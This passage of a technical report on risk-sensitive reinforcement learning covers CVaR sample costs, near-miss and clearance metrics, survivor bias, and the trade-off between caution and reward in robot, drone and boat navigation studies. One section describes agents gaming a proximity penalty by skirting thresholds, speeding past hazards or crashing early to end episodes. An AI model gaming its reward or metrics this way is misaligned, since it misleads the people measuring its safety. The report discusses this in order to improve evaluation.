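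The value of u(−H) is −H for a risk-neutral agent and −H/α for CVaR, so the CVaR bound grows with 1/α². An agent with α = 0.1 needs up to 100 times as many samples as a risk-neutral one, and an agent with α = 0.01 needs up to 10,000 times as many. Mortensen and Talebi also prove lower bounds showing that 1/α² is the correct rate for nested CVaR.

The cost of the entropic objective can rise much faster. Putting its utility function into the same bound gives:

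u(−H) = −(exp(β/(1 − γ)) − 1) / β

The bound contains the square of this, so for large β it grows roughly like exp(2β/(1 − γ)). When β/(1 − γ) is 1, the bound is about three times the risk-neutral one. It is about 870 times as large when the ratio is 5, and nearly five million times as large when the ratio is 10. With γ = 0.99, the ratio already reaches 10 at β = 0.1.

This is an upper limit, and an easy task may need far fewer samples. The hardest cases need so many because a rare loss of size L starts to dominate the entropic score when its probability is about exp(−βL), and an agent has to sample about exp(βL) times to see such a loss even once. With rewards between 0 and 1, L can be as large as 1/(1 − γ).

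Noorani and colleagues, by contrast, argue that exponential objectives improve sample efficiency and can speed up learning. The two results are compatible. Exponential weighting keeps every episode in the update, which may well help when β is small. The bound describes the hardest tasks and becomes enormous only when β/(1 − γ) is large.

The values of α used in practice also suggest that strong caution is hard to learn. Luo and Delage's CVaR actor-critic worked with α = 0.1 on small grids. For a simulated moon landing and a pendulum task, which both need neural networks, Luo and Delage tried 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and used 0.9 because smaller values, which make the agent more cautious, made performance worse. They suggest that strong risk aversion discourages the agent from exploring early in training, when it is still uncertain about its estimates.

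### Reading the curves together

Successful caution is much easier to tell from a failed run when the average return, CVaR at the final α, hazard entries and the share of episodes on each route are plotted together, because no single curve distinguishes the two. The route plot needs a category for episodes that never reach the goal.

| Average return | CVaR | Hazard entries | Route | Likely explanation |
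|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls somewhat | Rises | Fall | Moves to the detour | The agent is learning to be cautious |
| Falls to a floor | Rises, then stays flat | Fall to almost none | Rarely reaches the goal | The agent has given up and the update has vanished |
| Rises | Stays low | Continue | Stays near the hazard | The agent is still learning like a risk-neutral one |
| Low, but high with exploration off | Low, but high with exploration off | Stop with exploration off | Stays near the hazard | Random moves are causing the accidents |

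Both versions of each curve, with exploration on and off, are useful. In the guarded maze, the agent sampled its actions from its policy during training but always took the most probable action in tests. A policy that often reaches the long path by chance may never take it in a test. An agent that chooses a hazardous action with probability 0.4 and a safe one with probability 0.6 will also look perfectly safe in such tests, because it will always take the safe action.

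CVaR is the hardest of the four to measure. With 100 test walks on the edge route and α = 0.1, the true value is −35 and the estimate has a standard error of about 11. Luo and Delage estimated CVaR at α = 0.2 from the three worst of 15 episodes in their moon-landing and pendulum tests, so small differences between agents may be noise. The share of walks on each route is usually easier to estimate because the estimate uses every test walk.

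Caution can have no visible effect on the average return. In the moon-landing test of Luo and Delage's quantile method, landing on the right added random noise to the return, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100, so equally good landings on either side had the same average return. Agents trained with return capping and with quantile gradients both reached high returns quickly, but only the agent trained with quantile gradients landed on the left nearly every time.

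Averaging over training runs can hide one more failure. If 70% of walks across ten runs take the safe path, every agent may be taking it 70% of the time, or seven agents may always take it while three never do. Plotting each run separately distinguishes these cases.

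## How near misses and caution are measured

Hazard entries are the most direct evidence of how safe an agent is, but a fairly safe agent produces very few of them. If two agents enter the hazard in fractions p₁ and p₂ of their episodes, the usual approximation for the number of test episodes each agent needs is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 1% rate, as on the edge and middle routes of the three-route example, takes about 280 episodes per agent. Distinguishing 0.5% from 0.1% takes about 2,900, although one rate is still five times the other. Both figures are slightly too low because the approximation is rough when the expected counts are this small, and a standard correction adds about a sixth.

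Zero hazard entries in 500 episodes does not rule out an entry rate of about 0.6% per episode, because an agent with that rate has a 5% chance of avoiding the hazard in all 500.

Many robot experiments are much smaller than this. In *RCSP*, Han and Zhu (2026) report no collisions for a cautious planner in 60 simulated runs through bottlenecks with moving obstacles. That result is compatible with a true collision rate of almost 5%. In *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flew a simulated drone 20 times in each of six scenes, so one flight changes a scene's success rate by five percentage points. More test episodes reduce this noise, but not the differences between training runs.

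Near misses are much easier to collect than accidents. If only the edge route is close enough to the hazard to count as near, ten walks on each route would nearly always distinguish it from the middle route. In road safety, *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at junctions, likewise describes crashes as so rare and random that stable estimates often need long periods of observation.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tests a safety filter in simulated driving tasks, including merging onto a highway. The filter checks each action that a trained agent proposes and replaces the risky ones. The safety cost rises when the nearest vehicle is closer than a safety margin. Tomashevskiy uses proximity because collisions are rare in short simulations, while low separations are common enough to show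 changes in behaviour. The main result is still the collision rate, which fell from 8.2% without the filter to 0.7% with it across four driving tasks.

### The measures and their formulas

In the table, Dₜ is the distance from the agent to the nearest hazard at step t, and d is the threshold for "near".

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-entry rate | episodes with an entry ÷ all episodes | How close the other episodes came |
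| Near-hazard steps | number of steps with 0 < Dₜ ≤ d | Speed, direction and everything beyond d |
| Clearance | smallest Dₜ in the episode | How long and how often the agent was close |
| Time to collision | gap ÷ closing speed | Hazards that the agent passes without heading towards them |
| Distance at closest approach | length of p + t₀v (explained below) | Later turns and changes of speed |
| Proximity cost | sum of c(Dₜ) over all steps, where c rises as Dₜ falls | Whether the cost came from one very close pass or many mild ones |
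| Safe-route share | episodes on the safe route ÷ all episodes | How carefully the agent followed the route |
| CVaR of return | average of the worst fraction α of returns | Near misses that cost no reward, and the reason for a low return |

For round obstacles, Dₜ is the distance between the two centres minus both radii. Some experimenters, including Han and Zhu with their "signed clearance", let Dₜ go below zero when the bodies overlap, so that a collision lowers the average instead of being left out of it.

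Distance alone doesn't distinguish a slow approach from a fast one. A robot two metres from a wall has four seconds to react if it is moving towards the wall at 0.5 metres per second, but only one second at 2 metres per second. Time to collision captures this difference. But it is infinite for a robot driving parallel to a cliff ten centimetres from the edge, because the gap isn't closing. It therefore misses nearly all of the danger when the main risk is slipping sideways, as on the cliff grid.

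Post-encroachment time, a related measure from road research, suits crossing paths. It is the time between one road user leaving a point and another arriving there. *HERMES* cites a finding that automatically derived post-encroachment times were generally more robust than times to collision, though both were less reliable than values computed from exact trajectories. Simulators provide exact trajectories, so this lower reliability matters mainly for robots in the field.

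The closest approach combines distance and time. Let p be an obstacle's position relative to the agent and v its relative velocity. If both keep their present velocities, they are closest after a time t₀, at a distance d₀:

t₀ = −(p · v) / ‖v‖²

d₀ = ‖p + t₀v‖

An obstacle 4 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side, approaching at 2 metres per second, will be closest in 2 seconds, at a distance of 1 metre. If the time to closest approach, t₀, is negative, the closest approach is already over. Hart and Okhrin (2022) note in *Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance* that studies of ship traffic commonly use both t₀ and the distance at closest approach as indicators of collision risk.

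Mei and colleagues turn them into a graded score for near misses:

score = exp(−k t₀) × (1 − d₀/r)², if d₀ is less than r, and 0 otherwise

Here r is the sum of the drone's radius, the obstacle's radius and a safety buffer, and k sets how quickly the score falls for events further in the future. Mei and colleagues limit t₀ to a short prediction period because the assumption of constant velocity soon fails. With k = 1 per second and r = 1.5 metres, for example, the obstacle above scores about 0.015. The same pass half a second away would score 0.067, and an obstacle on course for a direct hit in two seconds would score 0.135. All three would be equal in a simple count with a threshold of r.

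Unlike these formulas, the measure Hart and Okhrin use takes account of how well the agent can manoeuvre. They try 121 combinations of forward force and turning force, hold each one constant for a fixed period, and calculate the share that ends in a collision. An agile robot can therefore score much lower than a clumsy one in the same spot. Hart and Okhrin consider the constant controls a weakness, because a real agent could react again a moment later.

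### How the threshold can reverse a comparison

Suppose the edge route spends 8 steps one cell from the hazard, and the middle route spends 9 steps two cells away. With a threshold of one cell, the edge route has 8 near-hazard steps per walk and the middle route has none. With a threshold of two cells, the counts are 8 and 9, so the middle route looks slightly more dangerous, even though the agent enters the hazard only a fifth as often on that route.

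The larger threshold counts two kinds of step equally, although one is much more dangerous than the other. If all hazard entries happen during near-hazard steps, the risk per near-hazard step is about 0.6% on the edge route (5% divided by 8) and about 0.1% on the middle route.

The physics of the task can suggest a sensible threshold. On a grid where a slip moves the agent by one cell, the distance to the hazard in cells is the number of slips it takes to cause an accident. For a vehicle, the braking distance can serve as the threshold. An experimenter should choose the threshold before running the tests and also give results for a few others, because a ranking that holds at one, two and three cells doesn't depend on which of those was chosen.

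Road research has no universal threshold for near misses that reinforcement learning studies could adopt. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes the usual hierarchy of road encounters. Interactions are ordinary encounters, conflicts are interactions that approach a collision, and near misses are conflicts severe enough to deserve a safety review, typically because some measure has crossed a threshold. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a position paper on crash prediction, there is no consensus on which times to collision are dangerous, except for very low values. Values between 1 and 2.5 seconds are ambiguous, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely.

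### Clearance among the survivors

Many robot studies average clearance only over successful runs, so if an agent crashes whenever the situation is hard, its average includes only the easy runs.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, provide a striking case. They trained a robot to cross a crowd of moving obstacles, with a safety layer that limits the CVaR of a safety margin, and compared it with an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. In a test with 30 obstacles, more than either had trained with, the results were:

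| | Robot with safety layer | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 7.8% | 57.6% |
| Successful runs | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| Clearance in successful runs | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Duration of successful runs | 16.25 s | 5.85 s |

The ordinary agent crashed in more than half its runs, but it looks more careful than the other agent if average clearance leaves out collisions. Counting each collision as zero clearance reverses the order. The ordinary agent's average falls to about 0.33 (0.424 × 0.77), while the other agent's is at least 0.56, even if its few timed-out runs also count as zero.

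Clearance also depends on duration because it is a minimum. The minimum over 16 seconds in a crowd tends to be lower than the minimum over 6 seconds, even for two equally careful robots. The clearances also vary a lot around their averages (±0.45 and ±0.73), so the gap of 0.13 is weak evidence about caution.

Mei and colleagues also calculate clearance from successful flights only. In a scene with 25 fixed and 25 moving obstacles, one competing method succeeded in 15% of its 20 flights, so its clearance figures come from three flights. With 15 fixed and 15 moving obstacles, the new method succeeded in 80% of flights with a minimum clearance of 0.43 metres, while its fastest competitor succeeded in 70% with 0.14 metres. The new method's average probably included more of the difficult flights, so counting only successful flights probably understated its advantage.

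Tomashevskiy reports that collisions fell with the safety filter, but so did minimum distances in most conditions, and interprets this as a sign that the filter is selective and not simply cautious. The distances look unreliable, because in two of the merging conditions the unfiltered agent's minimum distances (12.31 and 19.92) have the same digits as its collision rates (0.1231 and 0.1992), which suggests a mistake in the tables.

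One good way to avoid the survivor problem is to give all agents the same starting conditions and compare clearance only in the episodes that every agent survived. Another is to report the share of all episodes in which clearance fell below d, including episodes that ended in a collision. This second method doesn't require matched episodes and works at any threshold.

### Slow agents and long episodes

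Caution often slows an agent down, so it spends more time near whatever it passes. Suppose a robot records ten steps per second and travels 40 metres, 10 of them within a metre of a hazard. At a constant 1 metre per second, it records 100 steps within a metre of the hazard, but if it slows to half that speed there, it records 200.

| | Constant speed | Slower near the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Near-hazard steps per episode | 100 | 200 |
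| Share of steps near the hazard | 25% | 40% |
| Share of metres near the hazard | 25% | 25% |

The slower robot has more time to stop and is probably safer, but two of the three measures make it look worse. Measuring the share of metres is fairer when the hazard is fixed, like a pit. Measuring time is better when obstacles arrive at random, because the longer the robot stays near a crossing, the more likely one is to appear.

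Rates can also mislead in the other direction. If the constant-speed robot added a 40-metre loop through an empty room, both of its shares would halve to 12.5%, but its count per episode would stay at 100 because nothing had changed near the hazard. An experimenter therefore needs all three figures, as well as the robot's speed and the length of the episodes.

Collisions distort exposure further because they usually end the episode, so a robot that crashes early accumulates no further cost. In Han and Zhu's bottleneck tests, a planner modelled on a standard short-horizon method collided in every run, yet its average safety cost was 15.3, while their own planner never collided and had a cost of 17.4. Three other planners that collided in more than 90% of runs had costs between 44 and 79, so neither a high nor a low cost reliably indicated collisions.

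In another experiment, Han and Zhu added a safety filter to a standard navigation system. The filtered robot collided in 1 of 30 runs, compared with 14 of 30 for the best unfiltered version, and its runs lasted 31.7 seconds instead of 18.0. Yet its safety cost was slightly higher, at 0.428 against 0.408. If this cost is a rate, as Han and Zhu describe it, the longer runs can't explain the difference. The filtered robot may have spent a larger share of its time close to obstacles because it survived the crowded part of the course.

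### Whether near misses predict collisions

A near-miss count is a useful substitute for a collision count only if the two rise and fall together. The longest record of evidence on this comes from driving.

*Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used data from the 100-Car study, which recorded ordinary drivers with cameras and sensors. It defined a near-crash as a situation that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits. Near-crashes were 10 to 15 times as common as crashes, and each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23% higher expected number of crashes.

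If near misses were ten times as common as collisions, counting them would let an experimenter tell collision rates of 0.5% and 0.1% apart with about 280 episodes instead of 2,900. This works only if the ratio is the same for every agent, but Guo and colleagues found that it varied with traffic density, road curvature and surface condition. Combining crashes with near-crashes made their estimates of how much each risk factor raised the danger more precise, but consistently too low.

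The ratio also differs between the edge and middle routes. With a two-cell threshold, there are 19 near misses for each hazard entry on the edge route (950 to 50) and 99 on the middle route (990 to 10). Someone who measured the ratio on the edge route and applied it to the middle route would predict 52 hazard entries per 1,000 walks, but the true number is 10.

Another difficulty is that near misses and collisions may have different causes. In the 100-Car data, drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but in only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes and in 5 of 14 crashes. Part of this gap follows from the definition of a near-crash, which requires an evasive manoeuvre by someone, and Guo and colleagues found no evidence that the causes differed. Still, the gap suggests a problem for learning agents, because an agent that sees an obstacle late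 and swerves produces near misses, while one that fails to see it at all may collide with no near misses beforehand.

Later work on driving has not settled the question. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* (2014) warns of a severe risk of bias in how researchers select near-crashes. Both of its statistical methods showed a severe discrepancy involving rear-striking near-crashes in the 100-Car data. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), which rated 2,000 near-crashes from a later driving study by severity, is more positive. It concludes that moderate- and high-severity near-crashes can inform safety models, but that their value for predicting extreme crashes still needs work.

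The link can also change from place to place. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared hard braking per mile driven, measured through a car navigation system, with police records of crashes. After allowing for road type and other features, roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both California and Virginia, but the coefficient was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Using the Virginia coefficient in California would greatly overestimate how much crashes rise with hard braking.

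*Simulating the Unseen* describes measures of this kind as reliable for ranking encounters by severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk. The same limit seems sensible for reinforcement learning. If two agents differ only in their risk parameter and run in the same environment, fewer near misses are good evidence that one is safer. A claim that one agent is five times safer requires data on actual hazard entries, which the experimenter can collect by running enough episodes in a simulator.

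### When the agent trains on the measure

Near-miss counts are weaker evidence of caution when the reward includes a proximity cost, because the agent then learns to lower that cost by any means available. It can stay just outside the threshold, where the count is zero but the danger is nearly the same. It can also drive past the hazard twice as fast, which halves the number of near-hazard steps but quadruples the braking distance. If the collision penalty is too small, the agent can even gain by crashing early to end the episode.

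Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, trained a simulated car to cross junctions with penalties for being close to other vehicles and for short times to collision. The penalty for time to collision starts below 7 seconds and stops growing at 0.7 seconds, so the agent gains nothing from this penalty by improving an encounter from 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. They judged the car by its collisions, which the new penalties did not measure. In the lightest traffic, collisions fell from 35.5% to 19.6% of episodes when they added the penalties.

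In the same comparison, the share of episodes in which the car left the road rose from 0.2% to 7.3%. In the heaviest traffic, collisions fell from 62.7% to 38.8%, but departures from the road rose from zero to 12.8%, offsetting about half of the reduction in collisions. The penalties still helped overall, because the car reached its goal more often, but a count of close encounters with vehicles would not have included the departures from the road.

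A safety filter raises the same problem even when no training is involved. Tomashevskiy's filter blocks actions that score as too risky on its proximity measure, so a fall in that measure mainly confirms that the filter works as designed, and the fall in collisions is better evidence. Mei and colleagues include both their graded score and the current distance to obstacles in the drone's reward, so the success rate is more informative than the larger clearance.

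Near-miss counts can mislead when comparing risk-averse agents with agents that have a proximity penalty. An agent that maximises CVaR with a penalty only for hazard entries is not directly rewarded for avoiding near misses, so a low count is a by-product of its caution. An agent with a proximity penalty may have an equally low count but enter hazards more often. A fair comparison uses a measure that neither agent was trained on, such as time to collision when the penalty depends on distance, and checks the result against the rate of hazard entries.

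### What to report

A reader can check most claims about caution near a hazard if the experimenter gives at least the following:

- the number of training runs, the number of test episodes per run, and whether exploration was on during the tests
- hazard entries, time-outs and other failures as counts out of all episodes, with a confidence interval even when the count is zero
- the exact definition of a near miss, including how distance was measured, whether the start and goal areas count, and results for at least two other thresholds
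- near-hazard steps per episode, per step and per metre, with average speed and episode length
- the share of all episodes with clearance below each threshold, collisions included
- the share of episodes on each route
- the average return and CVaR at a stated α, with the same α for every agent in the comparison
- any measure in the results that was also part of the reward or of a safety filter

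## What caution costs in navigation experiments, and how to set the parameter

Caution can make a robot take longer, use more energy or complete fewer journeys. The size of these effects depends on its sensors and training as well as on the risk parameter. In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) used a single trained network to measure the effects at several levels of caution.

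### One network, four levels of caution

The simulated wheeled robot drove through a series of waypoints. It earned reward for moving towards the next waypoint, plus 10 for reaching the goal. It lost 10 for a collision and 0.02 at every step. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and a robot that reached its goal received a new one, so a faster robot could earn more.

Earlier agents of this kind needed a separately trained network for every α, but this agent used a single network that took α as an input alongside the sensor readings. Each training episode used a random α between 0 and 1, and the algorithm drew a new α whenever it reused a stored step. Experience gathered at one level of caution therefore helped train the network for all the others. A version that kept the original α for each stored step collided more often in most tests.

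Like most quantile-based agents, the robot used the fixed form of CVaR, so α = 0.25 does not refer to the worst quarter of episodes.

Choi and colleagues tested the robot in 50 environments it had never seen, with ten episodes in each, and repeated the test with two limited sensors. The narrow sensor covered a little over 40 degrees on either side of straight ahead. The sparse sensor had 18 thin beams spread in all directions. The table gives averages per episode.

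| α | Collisions, narrow | Reward, narrow | Collisions, sparse | Reward, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 458.8 | 0.55 | 505.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 452.0 | 0.42 | 507.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 451.3 | 0.29 | 512.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 403.9 | 0.19 | 487.8 |

With the narrow sensor, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 halved the collisions and reduced the reward by less than 2%. Lowering it again to 0.25 reduced the reward by another 10%, with no measurable benefit. Collisions rose from 0.59 to 0.67, but this is within the noise because the difference has a standard error of about 0.1.

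With the sparse sensor, the robot earned most at α = 0.5, where it had about half as many collisions as at α = 1, the risk-neutral setting. At α = 0.25 it collided about a third as often as at α = 1 and earned only 3% less, so α = 0.25 was a reasonable choice with this sensor, though a poor one with the other.

All four rows come from one network, so the differences between them aren't due to luck in separate training runs. A second training run could still have shifted the whole curve.

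Choi and colleagues also trained a network with the power-law distortion instead of CVaR. With the narrow sensor, it earned rewards between 507 and 515 at every setting, far more than with CVaR, and at η = −1.5 it had only 0.48 collisions per episode. The difference may arise because the power law still gives weight to ordinary outcomes. The advantage disappeared with the sparse sensor, where the power-law robot had between 0.17 and 0.23 collisions per episode but earned rewards of only 473 to 488.

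### Larger penalties and an office corridor

For comparison, Choi and colleagues trained a risk-neutral robot whose network took the collision penalty as an input. With the narrow sensor, raising the penalty from 10 to 20 barely changed collisions, from 1.60 to 1.58 per episode. With the sparse sensor, the same increase cut collisions from 1.23 to 0.81 and raised the reward from 490.8 to 506.1. The CVaR robot collided less than this at every α.

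Choi and colleagues conclude that risk-aware agents of this kind can do better than agents with a larger penalty. But even at α = 1, where it is risk-neutral, the CVaR network had fewer collisions (1.15 with the narrow sensor and 0.55 with the sparse one) than any of the penalty agents. Some of its advantage must therefore come from learning the return distribution rather than from caution.

The penalties also covered a small range. In the three-route example, an agent with α = 0.25 ranks the routes the same way as a risk-neutral agent with four times the penalty. A fair match for the most cautious robot might therefore be a penalty of 40, which nobody tested. With the narrow sensor, the robots with the larger tested penalties earned a reward of about 490, more than the CVaR robot earned at any α.

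The experimenters then put the trained networks on a real robot with four depth cameras and sent it along a 53.7-metre office course, once in each direction.

| Agent | Time out | Time back | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, learns only the average return | 115 s | 111 s | 5 |
| Trained for α = 0.25 only | 141 s | 128 s | 0 |
| Trained for α = 0.75 only | 104 s | 114 s | 0 |
| α as an input, set to 0.25 | 107 s | 114 s | 0 |
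| α as an input, set to 0.75 | 112 s | 109 s | 1 |

The slowest robot, set to α = 0.25, took 19% longer than the ordinary one. The delay came from that robot's particular trained network, not from the setting, since the network that took α as an input finished faster than the ordinary robot when set to the same value, also without a collision. Two runs per agent are too few to rank the cautious robots by safety, but the ordinary robot's five collisions in two runs clearly count against it.

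### Boats with hidden currents

Caution looks much less attractive in a newer test. In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) simulated a small boat that had to reach a goal among obstacles and whirlpools. Its sonar could detect the obstacles ahead but not the currents. They trained an implicit quantile network as a risk-neutral agent and changed α only after training.

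They also tried a new training method in which the agent weighted the quantiles at random each time it chose an action. The weights differed a lot early in training and gradually became equal. The aim was for the agent to practise acting under many attitudes to risk, including changes of attitude within one journey.

The task comes from *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, McConnell and Englot, 2023), which tested a standard network in 500 environments. The table compares the two studies at the hardest level, with eight whirlpools and ten obstacles.

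| α | Success, 2023 | Left the area, 2023 | Success, 2026, standard training | Success, 2026, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 3% | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 0.75 | 78% | 7% | 67.3% | 81.3% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 9% | 43.3% | 82.7% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 29% | 17.3% | 8.7% |

In the 2023 experiment, the cautious boat avoided obstacles better. Collisions and time-outs, calculated by subtracting the successes and the boats that left the area, fell from 21% at α = 1 to 11% at α = 0.25. But the boat kept so far from obstacles that it often left the test area, which counted as a failure. Leaving the area had not ended the episode during training, so the boat had never learned to stay inside.

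The 2026 study counted these departures as collisions, so its 90.7% collision rate for the newly trained boat at α = 0.25 doesn't show that the boat hit anything.

The two studies report similar results for the risk-neutral boat with standard training but very different results for the most cautious one, which succeeded in 60% of runs in one study and 17.3% in the other. Performance at strict settings seems to depend heavily on details of the trained network that hardly matter at α = 1.

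### Drones that spent energy instead of distance

In September 2026, Zhang, Yu and colleagues studied a swarm of simulated drones in *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms*. Their controller predicts where obstacles may move, samples many possible control sequences and favours those with a low cost, which includes the CVaR of coming too close to an obstacle. It does this without learning. Their α runs in the opposite direction to the one in this report, so their 0.9 appears here as 0.1.

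The experiments covered five levels of α with 15 to 35 moving obstacles, for 1,250 runs in total. The last column divides the extra energy by the gain in survival over the row above.

| α | Drones that survived | Lowest survival at any obstacle count | Control energy | Energy per extra point of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.8% | 92.2% | 136 J | – |
| 0.7 | 96.0% | 92.2% | 150 J | 12 J |
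| 0.5 | 96.5% | 92.6% | 165 J | 30 J |
| 0.3 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 187 J | 24 J |
| 0.1 | 97.6% | 95.0% | 232 J | 225 J |

Energy use and average survival both rose at every step. At the last step, energy use rose far more than at the others, while survival rose very little. According to the text of the study, neither extreme performs best overall, because very cautious manoeuvres leave a drone fewer ways to escape, but the averages don't show survival falling at the most cautious setting.

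Zhang, Yu and colleagues recommend α = 0.3, based on a score that combines survival and energy. That setting scores highest whether survival gets 50%, 70% or 90% of the weight. If survival got all the weight, α = 0.1 would score highest.

In a separate test with 20 moving obstacles, drones with α = 0.1 used 77% more energy than drones that reacted only to current distances, but their paths were only 3% longer. The extra energy went into harder manoeuvring, which path length does not measure. The cautious drones also flew slightly closer to one another, with a margin of 1.65 metres instead of 1.73.

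### Why a little caution can raise reward

With the sparse sensor, Choi and colleagues' robot averaged 6.8 points more at α = 0.5 than at α = 1, although in theory no agent can have a better average than a perfect risk-neutral one. It had 0.26 fewer collisions per episode, which at 10 points each explains 2.6 points of the difference. Shorter contacts may explain some of the rest, because the robot earned nothing for progress while it touched an obstacle. Part of the difference could also be chance, since its standard error is about 3.6.

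A risk-neutral robot can miss gains like these because training optimises a slightly different quantity from the one the test measures. With this robot's discount factor of 0.99, a reward 200 steps ahead counted for 13% of its value in training, whereas the test counted every step in full. The algorithm also gave the robot a bonus for acting unpredictably. Because of these differences, and because the trained network was imperfect, caution could improve the test results.

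Errors in the agent's estimates give another reason for caution. Suppose a robot can squeeze through a gap worth 8 or take a detour worth 10. It estimates the detour's value correctly, but its estimate for the gap is 12 half the time and 4 the other half. A risk-neutral robot takes the gap whenever its estimate is 12, so it earns 9 on average. If a cautious robot deducts 3 from the gap's estimate because the gap's returns vary widely, it values the gap at no more than 9, so it always takes the detour and earns 10.

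The same deduction does harm when the gap really is the better choice. Whether mild caution helps overall depends on how often the robot meets each case, so it has to be measured.

### How extreme caution fails

A very cautious agent may find no acceptable action. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that changes a planned action as little as possible to satisfy a safety rule. The rule limits how fast the CVaR of a safety margin may shrink from one step to the next. In a crowd, a strict α can rule out every action, including standing still, because the obstacles keep moving.

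They tested it in 120 layouts with five moving obstacles. At a fixed α of 0.01, the robot had an allowed action at every step in only one layout. It had no collisions, but only because the other 119 runs ended in failure when no allowed action remained. At α = 0.99, it succeeded in 57.5% of runs and collided in 10.8%.

Other cautious agents keep moving but don't arrive. In the easiest boat test of 2026, the newly trained boat succeeded in 8.7% of runs at α = 0.25. Its successful runs averaged 146 seconds, compared with 34 seconds at α = 1. A constant time penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the agent may predict a worse tail of returns for every route past the obstacles than for staying away.

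Strict settings also rely on the part of the distribution that the agent has learned least about. When Lin and colleagues trained their boat, each update used eight quantile fractions drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. On average, only two fell in the lowest quarter and fewer than one in the lowest tenth. At α = 0.25, the boat chose its actions using only that lowest quarter.

Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, estimated the CVaR of a heavy-tailed cost from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples. The estimate improved with more samples, but they warn that adding still more may not make the estimated distribution much more accurate. One reason may be that their smoothing method blurred each sample over a width of 0.3, even though all the costs lay between 0 and 1, which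 causes an error that extra samples cannot remove.

The boat also predicted the outcome of each action as if it would be risk-neutral afterwards. At α = 0.25 it wasn't, so its predictions were based on routes it would never take. Training a new boat with varied risk attitudes kept its success rate above 80% down to α = 0.5, but the rate still collapsed at 0.25.

### Drawing the trade-off curve

Settings of α are clearest to compare on a plot of average reward against hazard entries per episode, with one point for each setting and the points joined in order of α. An experimenter can then rule out any setting if another has both fewer hazard entries and a higher average reward.

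In Choi and colleagues' narrow-sensor results, α = 0.25 can be ruled out because α = 0.5 had fewer collisions and more reward. With the sparse sensor, α = 1 and α = 0.75 can be ruled out for the same reason, which leaves 0.5 and 0.25. Moving from 0.5 to 0.25 avoids 0.10 collisions per episode and lowers reward by 24.2, or 242 for each collision avoided.

The reward function already subtracts 10 for each collision. A designer should therefore pick α = 0.25 only if a collision does at least 242 units of damage beyond that, as much as the reward for reaching 24 goals. With the narrow sensor, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 reduces the reward by only about 13 units per avoided collision. These trade-offs are easier to discuss with a robot's owner than values of α.

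Comparing different risk measures on the same plot can change which robot looks best. With the narrow sensor, the power law at η = −1.5 beats every CVaR setting on both performance measures, so a designer who varied only CVaR's α would not find the best available robot.

The reward on such a plot has to use the same penalties for every agent, including those trained with larger penalties. Time-outs, departures from the area, and any energy or time that the reward leaves out need their own plots against α.

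### Choosing a fixed level

The simplest way to set α is to try several values and keep the best, which requires little compute when the network takes α as an input. The tests should use environments the agent did not train in, and the final result should come from a third set that was not used to choose α.

Skipping that third set makes the chosen setting look better than it is. Suppose five values of α all have a true success rate of 80%, and an experimenter tests each in 100 episodes. The highest of the five measured success rates will average 84.7% by chance alone.

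Values of α for the sweep are better spaced by a constant ratio than evenly, because in simple cases the weight on a hazard is proportional to 1/α. Lowering α from 1 to 0.9 raises the weight by 11%, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles it. Values such as 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25 raise the weight by about 40% each time. If the agent's route changes between two of these values, more values between them are worth testing.

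A sensible rule is to decide on the highest acceptable rate of hazard entries, discard every setting whose confidence interval extends above it, and choose the remaining setting that earns the most reward. If no setting remains, the experimenter needs more test episodes or a safer agent.

The result may not carry over to other conditions, as Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues argued in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their older experiment used a grid with lava, where wind could turn the agent. They calculated return distributions for a light south wind, then tested values of α in steps of 0.1 under four winds, with 100 episodes for each. The best values were 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, though the study's table and text differ on whether 0.1 was best for the north wind or the east wind.

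Those four numbers are weaker evidence than they look. In the original wind no setting failed, so 0.4 only tied for best. With the north wind, failure rates ranged from 22% to 33%, with an average of 27%. If α had no effect, the failure rates from ten tests of 100 episodes each would typically span about 14 percentage points, more than the 11 observed. The spread with the east wind, from 34% to 49%, is also about what chance would produce.

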